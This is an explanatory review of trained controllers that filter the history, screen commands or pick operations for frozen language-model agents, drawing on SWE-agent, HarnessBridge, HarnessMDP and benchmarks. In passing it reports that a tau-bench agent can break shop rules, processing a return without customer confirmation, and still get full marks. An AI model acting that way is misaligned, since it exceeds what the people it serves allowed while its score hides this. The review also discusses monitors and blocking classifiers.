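# Trainable controllers between language model agents and their environments

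## Agents, environments and the software between them

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or run a test, and it retains nothing between calls. A language model agent combines a model with ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results as text. Developers use these agents to repair code, run terminal commands, query databases and handle customer requests.

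The acting model is the language model that proposes actions. Papers also call it the generator, executor or solver. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a terminal, a code repository, a database, an application or a simulated customer. The harness is all the software around the acting model, including its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes sandboxes and permission boundaries in the harness.

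The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" don't have settled meanings. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. It adds that for products such as Claude Code, "harness" refers to everything except the model. The broader meaning is more useful for discussing control, because prompts and code can both determine what the model sees.

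### One turn of a bug fix

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness for fixing bugs in Python repositories, and one of its examples shows the loop in detail. The bug is in a 3,093-line file that solves equations, where one branch of the code needs a check that all the powers in an equation are the same.

A turn begins with a history of the bug report and every earlier command and output. The harness converts this history into a prompt. SWE-agent puts instructions, documentation and sometimes a worked demonstration at the front, keeps the last five outputs in full and collapses each older one into a single line. The model therefore sees only the version of the history that a hand-written rule produces.

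The model then writes a short thought and a command, in this case to replace lines 404 to 407 of the open file. The harness parses this text and, if the format is wrong, returns an error message and prompts the model again until the response is valid. It then deletes all the error messages except the first. Next, the harness runs a linter, a program that looks for syntax errors. If the edit would break the file, the harness discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Otherwise, the harness applies the edit.

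The harness again returns only a selection of the output to the model. The file viewer displays at most 100 lines, with a count of the lines above and below. A search returns at most 50 hits, and if there are more, the model gets no hits, only advice to narrow the search. When a command prints nothing, the harness adds a message that the command ran successfully. This observation joins the history, and the next turn starts. The run ends when the model submits its work or has spent four dollars, in which case the harness submits whatever edits exist. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with its observations, model outputs, tool calls and results.

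Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBridge*, whose system trains a small model to do part of the harness's work, write the plain loop in two lines:

aₜ ~ π(· | s, q, Hₜ)

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ∪ {aₜ, oₜ}

The acting model π samples an action aₜ given the system prompt s, the task q and the history Hₜ. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the action and observation are added to the history. A real harness, however, edits the history before the model receives it and sends only some of the proposed actions to the environment.

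These details affect the results. Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using the same model (GPT-4 Turbo) and the same 300 bugs. The complete harness solved 18.0%. Removing the special editing command reduced this to 10.3%, and showing whole files instead of 100 lines reduced it to 12.7%. A search tool that showed hits one by one scored 12.0%, worse than having no search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to page through every hit until it used up its budget or context window. Removing the linter or keeping the full history each lowered the score by three points, or nine bugs, which chance might explain. Chance is less likely to explain the 23 bugs lost without the editing command.

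### Why long tasks made the harness matter more

Over a hundred turns, the harness makes several hundred decisions whose effects build on each other, compared with almost none when a model answers a single question.

If each turn adds m tokens (words or pieces of words) to the history and the harness resends the whole history every turn, the model has read m·n(n+1)/2 tokens after n turns. At 1,000 tokens a turn, that is 78,000 tokens after 12 turns and about 5 million after 100. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, but it does not increase the amount of text a model can take in at once.

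Errors also compound. In SWE-agent's runs, an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. The history can also become outdated. A file printed at turn 10 may have changed by turn 40, but the old printout stays in the history unless something removes it. Fu and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the system around the model limits an agent's autonomy, as does the model's own reasoning. That seems right for long tasks.

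### Three things that learning can change

A developer who wants a better agent can train the acting model's weights. Training requires access to those weights, which buyers of a commercial model do not have, and it changes the model for every other use.

The developer can also leave the model frozen, with its weights fixed, and revise the harness's text and code. People did this by hand for years, and programs now do it too. Meta-Harness, from 2026, searches automatically for better harness code. The revision happens between runs. During a run, the harness is fixed text and code that a person could read.

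The remaining option is a controller, a trained component of the harness that decides at run time what passes between the acting model and the environment, or which operation comes next. It has its own weights and typically runs at every step, so the harness can treat two similar situations differently without anyone having written a rule for the difference.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, make nearly the same division. They use separate symbols for the frozen model, its configuration (prompts and harness settings) and the parameters of an optional external controller, and they note that a developer can adjust the configuration and the controller together. They also distinguish the controller from a trained model that revises harness code between tasks, such as the editor in Harness-R1. The developers of Harness-R1 trained this editor by scoring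 its edits on reruns of a frozen agent.

Yi and Song (2026) apply the same test in *HarnessMDP*, comparing methods by whether they exercise control step by step. GEPA, which rewrites prompts using execution feedback, and AFlow, which searches over workflows, do not. Their own controller does, because it picks the next operation (such as retrieve, check, revise or submit) based on the state of the run so far.

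### Hard cases

The definition makes two demands. Somebody must have trained the component for its job, and it must decide something while the agent is running.

A hand-written output parser sits where a controller would and can reject the model's output, but it doesn't count as trainable because a person wrote its rules and can read them. The same is true of SWE-agent's linter. A general-purpose model prompted to summarise the history is less clear-cut. It belongs with the hand-built harness because it wasn't trained for this work and developers change its behaviour by editing the prompt.

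A prompt tuned once before deployment fails the other requirement, because it cannot adapt when something unexpected happens during a run. An optimiser may have tried thousands of versions, which is learning in a loose sense, but the result is a fixed string.

A trained router, which picks the model to call, counts as a controller if it chooses again at every step, because it is then selecting the next operation. A router that reads a request once and sends it to a cheap or expensive model does not count, because it finishes before the agent takes its first step. Orchestrators, which coordinate several agents, are harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides their work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Its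 clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An orchestrator that holds the task itself and hands out pieces of it is better described as an acting model whose tools are other agents.

A safety classifier, trained to recognise dangerous text or commands, counts as a controller if it can block a command before it reaches the environment. Its developers train it on examples of harm rather than for task success, so its purpose differs from that of most controllers, but it sits in the same place between agent and environment. If it only logs a score for someone to read later, it is a monitor, because it does not affect the run.

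### From hand-built interfaces to small trained helpers

SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 bugs in the original SWE-bench collection. The best earlier system, which did not interact with the code, solved 3.8%. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, lists the main interfaces that other groups built around the same time. AutoCodeRover let the model look up classes and methods by name. OpenHands grew into a general platform. RepairAgent used a finite-state machine, a fixed chart of stages, to limit which tools the model could use at each stage, in effect a hand-written way of choosing the next operation.

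Some systems have simplified the software between the model and its environment. Agentless replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, and it performed competitively. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a plain Bash shell, a setup close to the one that did much worse than SWE-agent's own interface with GPT-4 Turbo. An interface that helps one model may not help another.

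The idea of steering a large frozen model with a small trained one is older than most of these harnesses. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, trained versions of T5, a model with at most 750 million parameters in their experiments, to write a hint for each input to a larger model such as ChatGPT. For news summaries the hint was a list of keywords to cover. They first trained the small model on keywords from reference summaries, then improved it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The reward for a hint z on an article x was

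r(x, z) = R(x, y) − β log [π(z | x) / p₀(z | x)]

Here y is the summary that the frozen model writes after reading x and z, R is the summary's score against the reference, and the last term penalises the small model π for drifting too far from its starting point p₀. The formula needs only ChatGPT's output, not access to its internals, so the method works on a model available only through a paid interface. With 4,000 training articles, the overlap scores rose by 4–13%. The method has no environment and gives only one hint per input, so it is a forerunner of the controller rather than an example of one.

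In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to agents. When a frozen GPT-3 or GPT-4 failed at a task, a trained 7-billion-parameter model read the trajectory and wrote a short diagnosis and a new plan, which went into the prompt for the next attempt. The trained model's reward was the change in the agent's score from one attempt to the next. They ran the acting model at temperature zero, which removes most of its randomness, so that they could attribute the change to the advice. They formally treated the frozen model as part of the environment, which makes training the small model an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Yi and Song set up their controller in the same way.

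Retroformer's gains were uneven. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, its agent with GPT-3 solved all 134 tasks within four retries, against 84% for Reflexion, a similar method whose advice came from an untrained helper. Retroformer scored 54% to Reflexion's 50% on 100 search questions, and 36% to 35% on 100 shopping tasks. Only the AlfWorld gap is large enough to rely on. Retroformer's helper also gives advice only between attempts, whereas the controllers of 2026 make decisions during them.

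### Measures and benchmarks

Success rate is the share of tasks whose final result passes the benchmark's checks. Token usage is the number of tokens the acting model reads and writes during a run, though some papers count only the tokens it reads. Leaving out the controller's own tokens makes the controller look more efficient than it is.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts, so pass@1 is its average success rate on a single attempt. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and estimates it as C(c, k)/C(n, k). A task that an agent solves in 5 of 10 runs has a pass@2 of 78% and a pass^2 of 22%.

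The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench) has an agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer, and compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. An agent can still get full marks if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

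SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, screened by engineers, with hidden tests to check each fix. OpenAI, which published it, stopped using it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. Every leading model tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

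In November 2025, Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for agents working at a command line, in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. Each task has an instruction, a sealed-off computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark comes with a standard harness, Terminus 2, which researchers often use as a baseline. The Terminal-Bench team corrected 28 of the tasks in May 2026 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Harder versions have followed, and the team reported that the best agents scored about 34% on version 3.0 when it was released.

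Broken tests do limited damage to a comparison of two harnesses around the same frozen model, because both harnesses are tested on the same ones. Memorised answers are a subtler problem, because a model that has already memorised the fix gains little from a good search tool. A benchmark in the model's training data could therefore understate the improvement from a better harness.

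## Controllers that filter observations and actions

HarnessBridge, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, is a trained controller with two jobs. It edits the history before the acting model reads it, which they call observation projection, and it checks each proposed command before the environment runs it, which they call action projection. A single model with 0.8 billion parameters does both jobs, with a different written instruction for each, and the acting model stays frozen.

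### How the two filters work

In the plain loop, the acting model π chooses its action aₜ from the system prompt s, the task q and the whole history Hₜ. HarnessBridge adds one step before that choice and one after it:

H̃ₜ = P_obs(s, q, Hₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | s, q, H̃ₜ)

a′ₜ = P_act(s, q, Hₜ, aₜ)

The acting model receives only the edited history H̃ₜ, and the environment receives only the filtered action a′ₜ. But the action filter reads the full history, so it can reject a command because of an old error message that is no longer in H̃ₜ.

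The observation filter gives each earlier turn hᵢ one of three labels. "Pass" leaves the turn as it was, "compress" replaces it with a summary and "drop" removes it. The result is

H̃ₜ = (Uₜ, h̃₁, …, h̃ₜ)

where h̃ᵢ is the turn in its new form and Uₜ, the active-state index, is a short list at the top of things the acting model should keep in view, such as unresolved errors, constraints and pending goals. In practice the controller writes out only its changes, and ordinary code leaves the other turns alone and assembles the prompt. The instructions ask for summaries of one to three sentences that copy file paths, line numbers and error codes exactly. The code protects the most recent turns, and filtering starts only when the history passes a set length. Wang and colleagues chose lengths between 10 and 50 turns, depending on the acting model and the benchmark.

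The harness also keeps the raw history and makes each new view from it, so a turn that the controller summarised badly can still appear in full later. Many compressors overwrite the history instead, so their later summaries build on earlier mistakes.

The action filter returns a decision dₜ and, if it rejects the command, some feedback ρₜ:

P_act(s, q, Hₜ, aₜ) = (dₜ, ρₜ), with dₜ ∈ {pass, reject} and ρₜ = (concern, evidence, suggestion)

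The concern is what is wrong with the command, the evidence is a quotation from the task or the history, and the suggestion is something better to do. After a rejection, nothing happens in the environment, and the acting model reads the feedback and tries again. The instructions list four typical mistakes: making an edit that misses the real mechanism of the bug, submitting without testing, exploring further after finding the bug, and persisting with an approach that earlier output contradicts.

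The controller must let a command through if it can't quote any evidence. It should also let through a first attempt at a fix, and stop rejecting the same kind of fault after three rejections have had no effect. Its rejections are capped at 5 per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 10 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Two bug fixes

Wang and colleagues illustrate the observation filter with a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Django could lose data when a program saved a parent record after attaching it to a child. By turn 67, the acting model had built up more than sixty messages from searching, reading code and trying fixes. Its latest command had failed because the test script, runtests.py, was not in the current directory.

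The controller kept the bug report, the first turn and the two latest turns in full. It reduced turns 2 to 7 to three notes on the relevant files, the cause of the bug and the wrong value that reproduced it (an order's ID was empty when it should have been "foo"). It dropped turns 8 and 9. At the top it added an unresolved issue: the test command had failed, and the agent still needed the right path to the script. This note repeated information from turn 66, which was still shown in full. The note would become useful once turn 66 was old enough to compress, but the example stops before then.

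The action filter's example involves a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays, that affected sums requiring a minimum number of valid values. The acting model had found the faulty code but then spent more than ten turns without progress. It proposed a script that imitated the calculation in NumPy, a more basic library, without running the code it had changed. The controller rejected the script on the grounds that the model kept simulating the logic. It suggested running the real test case against the modified library, which the model did in its next command.

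That intervention was sensible. The published example contains a concern and a suggestion but no quotation from the history, although the controller is instructed to include one. The developers also picked the example, so it can't show how often a rejection helps.

### Training examples from solved tasks

To make training data, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified. The model served both as the acting model and, with a long prompt, as the controller. The runs produced about 40,000 candidate decisions. Wang and colleagues kept only decisions from solved tasks and had another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, grade them.

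The researchers kept a rejection in the training data only if the history supported it, the acting model then corrected itself, and the intervention saved turns or tokens. Rejections were rare, so they used equal numbers of rejections and passes so that the small model would not learn to pass everything. For the observation filter, they mixed examples with different history lengths to keep the model from always compressing heavily or always keeping everything. They fine-tuned the 0.8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the resulting 2,682 action decisions and 2,723 edited histories.

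Wang and colleagues train the small model to imitate a larger model's decisions, although they describe the harness as learnable end to end. The training examples are decisions that passed a filter, and task success affects only which examples are kept.

The source of the training examples is a bigger problem. They came from SWE-bench Verified, which is also one of the two test benchmarks. Wang and colleagues don't mention holding out any tasks, so the controller may have trained on runs of the same bugs it was later tested on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the cleaner test because none of the training data came from it.

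### Three more tasks out of 89

The comparison below is with Terminus 2, the standard Terminal-Bench harness. Token figures are the acting model's average input per task, in millions. Differences in task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Benchmark and acting model | Terminus 2 | HarnessBridge | Difference in tasks | Tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | | | | |
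| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30.3% | 33.7% | +3 | 2.31 → 1.23 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.1% | 20.2% | +1 | 1.87 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 18.0% | 22.5% | +4 | 9.80 → 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 0 | 9.41 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.4% | 53.9% | +4 | 2.18 → 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.3% | 57.3% | 0 | 1.02 → 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 65.2% | +1 | 0.26 → 0.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | | | | |
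| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.6% | 60.2% | −7 | 1.47 → 1.13 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.2% | 46.0% | +4 | 1.51 → 1.48 |

Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once. A second run of the same harness could easily differ by three or four tasks, so no single row is good evidence of a higher success rate. The seven Terminal-Bench rows together are slightly stronger evidence, with five gains, two ties and no losses. Across these rows, which all use the same 89 tasks, the total solved rose from 260 to 273 out of 623 attempts, an average gain of about two percentage points. There is no clear gain on SWE-bench Verified, even though the training data came from there.

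The text of the paper makes the improvement look larger. It reports gains of 11.2 and 8.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench for the two open models, but these are relative gains. The gains in percentage points were 3.4 and 1.1. The 11.2 is the percentage increase from 30.3 to 33.7. The 8.4 is based on a score of 20.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the results table gives 20.2%, and no whole number of tasks out of 89 gives 20.7%. For GPT-5.4-Nano, the text gives a baseline of 15.7% and the table gives 18.0%. If those come from two runs of Terminus 2, the baseline alone varied by two tasks between them.

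HarnessBridge beat most of the other harnesses in the comparison, often using far fewer tokens. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% of tasks and used 5.92 million tokens per task, about five times as many as HarnessBridge. Meta-Harness had the best score with GLM-4.7-Flash on that benchmark, 49.6%, after only three rounds of its automatic search.

### What the token savings are worth

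The reduction in tokens is the stronger result. GPT-5.4 solved as many tasks as before while reading about a tenth as much.

Most of the saving on the two open models probably came from tasks that neither harness could solve. Wang and colleagues sorted 178 tasks, evidently the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for each model, by outcome. Where both harnesses succeeded, the average run fell from 22 turns to 19 and from 0.39 to 0.21 million tokens. Where both failed, it fell from 71 turns to 37 and from 3.11 to 1.20 million tokens. The scores imply that both failed on at least 86 of the 178. Failing sooner is useful, but the 46% token saving on tasks that both solved is more relevant to users who care about finished work.

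Wang and colleagues emphasise the tasks that only HarnessBridge solved, where it took 18 turns and Terminus 2 took 52. This comparison is biased because Terminus 2 failed all of these tasks, and it tended to run long when it failed.

The token counts also leave out the controller, which processed about three times as many tokens as the acting model. Wang and colleagues estimate the controller's computation in an appendix. They reason that a 0.8-billion-parameter model needs 0.8/35, or 2.3%, as much computation per token as a 35-billion-parameter one, so three times as many tokens add about 6.9% to the computation.

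But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name). The controller therefore needs 0.8/3, or 27%, as much computation per token, and three times as many tokens add 80%. The total is then about 96% of what Terminus 2 needed on Terminal-Bench and about 138% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are rough because they ignore memory and the extra work of attending to long inputs. Even so, the claim that HarnessBridge reduces total computation in every setting looks doubtful for the small open models. For a large commercial model, the controller's share is probably minor.

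Caching could also make the saving in money far smaller than 90%. Providers charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, and a harness that only appends to its history gets this discount on nearly everything it resends. When HarnessBridge changes the index at the top or summarises an old turn, all the text after that point counts as new and loses the discount. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, 9.41 million mostly cached tokens would cost about as much as 0.94 million new ones, and GPT-5.4 read 0.99 million tokens under HarnessBridge. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, acknowledge the same drawback in AdaCoM, their trained compressor.

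Filtering text once, as it arrives, avoids this. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that reading files and directories took up 76% of the tokens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through mini-SWE-agent. They added an optional field to the reading tools, where the acting model can write a question describing what it is looking for. A trained model with 0.6 billion parameters then scores every token for relevance to the question, averages the scores over each line and returns only the lines above a threshold. If the acting model leaves the question out, it gets the whole text, so it keeps some control over what it sees.

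On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the average API cost per task from $0.50 to $0.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.055 to $0.035 with GLM-4.6. The agents also solved seven more of the 500 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six more with GLM-4.6, but chance could explain these gains. The cost reductions of 27% and 36% are smaller than HarnessBridge's best token reductions, but they measure spending directly.

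### Learning what to leave out

For each turn, Wang and colleagues measured how often the HarnessBridge controller summarised it in later views of the history. The average was 3.1% for test runs, 14.5% for Git commands (which show or record changes to the code), 21.6% for file edits, 25.0% for searches, 26.0% for file reads and 38.8% for turns with reasoning but no command.

This order is sensible, since a test result usually stays relevant for longer than a passing thought. But the controller is already instructed to favour keeping test output and error messages, so it discovered little by itself. The active-state index seems to do little, as the controller promoted material to it from 2.4% of reasoning turns and from no test runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the index preserves key facts from the turns that the controller compresses, but at these rates the summaries must contain nearly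 all of the information.

Training matters. An untrained version of the same 0.8-billion-parameter model, given only the instructions, scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench, solving five fewer tasks than Terminus 2 did without a controller. An untrained 35-billion-parameter controller scored 29.2% using 0.53 million tokens, less than half as many as the trained HarnessBridge used.

Two other groups compared trained and untrained compressors and saw a similar pattern, but they trained theirs by reinforcement learning. Like Retroformer and HarnessMDP, they treated the frozen acting model as part of the environment.

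AdaCoM's manager, a model with 4 billion parameters, edits the list of messages before each step of a web search. It can rewrite, merge or delete any message, and can even change whether a message appears to come from the system, the user or the assistant. Yi and colleagues trained it on several runs of each question, giving every edit the score

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢᴿ + α Aᵢ,ₜ^Q

Here Aᵢᴿ measures how much better run i's final answer was than those of the other runs. Aᵢ,ₜ^Q makes the same comparison for signals at step t, and α sets how much those signals count. The step signals penalise edits that leave the context too long or invalid, and edits after which the agent repeats an identical tool call. They reward edits that come just before the agent finds a document it needs.

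In *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter curator that writes a new memory at each step from the old memory, the last action and the latest observation. The acting model sees only this memory and the current observation. The curator's reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise.

| Compressor, benchmark | No compressor | Untrained | Trained |
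|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessBridge, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.3% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| AdaCoM, BrowseComp-Plus (web search), average of four acting models | 24.2% | 22.0% | 33.6% |
| Li and colleagues, WebArena (websites), GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSearch (questions), GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 30.4% | 34.9% |

In three of the four rows, the untrained compressor did worse than no compressor. AdaCoM's result is the most solid, because it averages three runs on 150 questions for each acting model. Kimi-K2's score almost doubled, from 18.6% to 36.2%, while GLM-4.5-Air's rose only from 32.6% to 35.3%. About 43% of Kimi-K2's tool calls had been repeats, and a record of past attempts helped it stop repeating them. The managers also learned to compress by different amounts, leaving an average of about 1,900 tokens of context for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest of the four acting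 models, and 7,000 for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest.

The WebArena gains are uneven. With Gemini 3.0 Flash as the acting model, success rose from 36.4% to 41.2%, which is eight more tasks out of 165, and seven of those eight were map tasks.

All these studies score a compressor mainly by whether whole runs succeed, and this can hide damage. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured individual compressions. They restored the environment to the moment when a summary c replaced the context z, then let the agent continue nine times from each, with no further compression. The harm is the difference in average success:

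H = Q(z) − Q(c)

Of 197 compressions in 82 runs, only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. But harmful compressions were common even in successful runs, where 27 of 130 lowered the chance of success.

This is a problem for HarnessBridge's training data, since keeping only solved tasks wouldn't have removed such summaries. Its grading model, which compares each summary with the original turn and checks what later turns relied on, may have caught some of them. Min and colleagues also found that compression first makes success less consistent, with the share of tasks solved in all three runs falling faster than the share solved at least once. HarnessBridge ran each task only once, so its results can't show this effect. The comparison is imperfect because Min and colleagues permanently replaced the context with the summary, and they improved their compressor by rewriting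 its prompt rather than training any weights.

A summary can omit standing instructions, such as a rule never to touch a certain directory, as well as facts. If the tests still pass, the success score won't reflect the omission.

### Learning what to reject

The evidence for the action filter is weaker. Wang and colleagues removed each filter in turn on Terminal-Bench, and success fell for both open models each time. Their chart shows no exact values, and the drops could be due to chance because each setup was run only once on the 89 tasks.

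A preliminary test of the action filter compared three settings. A rules-only version, which blocked malformed, empty or repeated commands, scored 60.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on Terminal-Bench. A tolerant version, close to the one described above, scored 61.5% and 30.3%, and a strict version scored 56.7% and 25.8%. Without a controller, Terminus 2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 61.6% and 30.3% and used about the same number of tokens as the tolerant version. The test probably used the same acting model, in which case tolerant rejection alone had no measurable effect and strict rejection lowered both scores.

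Over-rejection appeared again when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the training data from runs of DeepSeek-V4. They first kept rejections from all solved tasks, including those where intervention had made the run longer. This controller rejected about 37% of commands, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from a baseline of 57.3% to 48.3%, a loss of eight tasks. When they kept only examples from runs that had become more efficient, the rejection rate fell to 18% and the score rose to 59.6%, above the baseline.

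A controller can also give advice that the acting model is free to ignore. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to read a coding agent's trajectory every 5 or 10 steps, point out errors and suggest a direction. Both critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller one then trained on pairs of better and worse critiques.

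The best trained critic raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points across six acting models, and every gain was statistically significant. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for HarnessBridge's rejections. In some cases, the improvement again depended on training. With GPT-OSS-120B, an untrained critic reduced success from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%.

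The largest gain was for GLM-4.7-Flash, which started at 21.6% in this study but at 45.4% in the HarnessBridge comparison, though both used the same benchmark and mini-SWE-agent. In the runs of Gandhi and colleagues, only 36% of its attempts ended with a submission within the 150-step budget. The critic, helped by a fixed reminder to submit before the steps ran out, raised this to 83%. Part of the gain therefore came from getting the agent to submit its work, and a longer budget might have had a similar effect.

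Gandhi and colleagues also told their critics not to write commands or code. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and gave detailed advice, the agent often copied it. In 23 of 50 tasks, more than 30% of the submitted lines came from the critic. Copying works when the critic is a better programmer than the agent, but a small critic usually isn't.

The acting model can also decide when to call a trained critic. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), it can do so up to three times per run, and the calls don't count against its action limit.

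All of these systems judge actions by whether they help finish the task. HarnessBridge can block commands, but this is not a safety check, because none of its four named faults concerns damage, privacy or exceeding permissions. The grading model that selected its training data gave a "bias safety" score, but this measured bad habits in the data, such as rejecting commands too early in a run. The training-data filter also worked against caution, because it would have excluded a rejection that prevented damage but made the run longer.

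Wang and colleagues tell the controller to pass a command when in doubt, because a false rejection wastes a turn while the agent can recover from a bad command. This default is reasonable in a benchmark's disposable environment, but it is unsafe when a command could delete a customer database. A rule that stops the controller from objecting after three rejections is unsafe for the same reason.

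## Controllers that choose the next operation

The action filter in HarnessBridge can intervene only after the acting model has proposed a command. In HarnessMDP, which Yi and Song released in July 2026, the controller first picks the kind of operation, and the frozen acting model then supplies the content.

### Seven operations

Yi and Song treat a run as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, a sequence of limited length in which each decision depends on the current state and helps determine the next state. The state contains what the harness can observe: progress so far, drafts, evidence, tool outputs, check results, failures, the remaining budget and operations already used. It leaves out the acting model's internal activations, so the controller doesn't need access to them.

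The controller chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. Software specific to each type of task, called a domain adapter, blocks choices that are invalid at that point and turns the chosen operation into a concrete action. In a coding task, "check" could mean running the tests. In customer service, it could mean comparing a proposed refund with the shop's rules. One step looks like this:

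aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

uₜ = D(aₜ, sₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ E(· | uₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The controller π picks an operation aₜ in state sₜ, and the adapter D converts it into the action uₜ. The environment E returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and U updates the state. The controller also decides when the agent has done enough, and ends the run by picking "submit". Otherwise, the run ends at the maximum number of steps.

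### Learning from stored runs

Reinforcement learning usually alternates between collecting new runs and updating the policy, which is expensive when each run involves many calls to a large model. Yi and Song instead collected all their runs beforehand, some with the original harness and some with exploratory versions of it, and trained the controller on this fixed collection. Each run i has a single return Gᵢ, the score of its final result on a rubric for the task, and individual operations receive no reward of their own.

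Training compares each run with the other stored runs of the same task:

Aᵢ = Gᵢ − (average return of the stored runs of task xᵢ)

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ / β)

L(θ) = −E[ wᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Aᵢ, the task-centred advantage, is how much better or worse a run did than usual for its task. The exponential turns it into a positive weight wᵢ. Minimising the loss L makes the controller, with parameters θ, more likely to choose the operations in the stored runs, and runs with larger weights count for more. This method is called advantage-weighted regression.

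Suppose three stored runs of one task have returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. With β = 0.3, the weights are e¹ = 2.72, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37. The best run gets 67% of the total weight, up from a third under equal weighting. With β = 0.1 it would get 95%, and with a very large β all three runs would count about equally, as in plain imitation. Yi and Song don't report the β they used.

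If only the best of the three runs included a check, the weighted share of runs with a check would rise from 33% to 67%, although nobody had rewarded checking. Yi and Song prove the general rule. For any measure Ψ of how a run behaves, reweighting the stored runs changes its average by

ΔΨ = Cov(w, Ψ) / E[w]

A habit therefore spreads if it tends to occur in runs with high weights. The rule describes the reweighted data, and a deployed controller may behave differently.

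The weights come from comparing runs within a task, because some tasks are harder than others. For example, an easy task might have two runs that both score 0.9 without a check, while a hard task has one run that scores 0.5 with a check and one that scores 0.3 without. The run with a check scores below the average of all four runs but above the other run on the same task.

The weights are also crude because every decision in a run gets the same one, so a pointless retrieval in an excellent run counts as much as the step that made it succeed. Only a large and varied collection of runs can average this out. When all the stored runs of a task earned the same return, even zero, they all have a weight of 1. Training then gives as much weight to imitating runs from a task where every run failed as to imitating average runs from a task where some succeeded.

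Training can make a pattern in the stored runs more common, but it can't teach the controller a strategy that none of them contain. The original harness checked its work before submitting in only one of the 1,080 evaluation runs in the six main task types, so the examples of checking probably came mostly from the exploratory versions. If those versions had never checked their work either, no choice of weights could have taught the controller to do so.

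### Why checking earns no bonus

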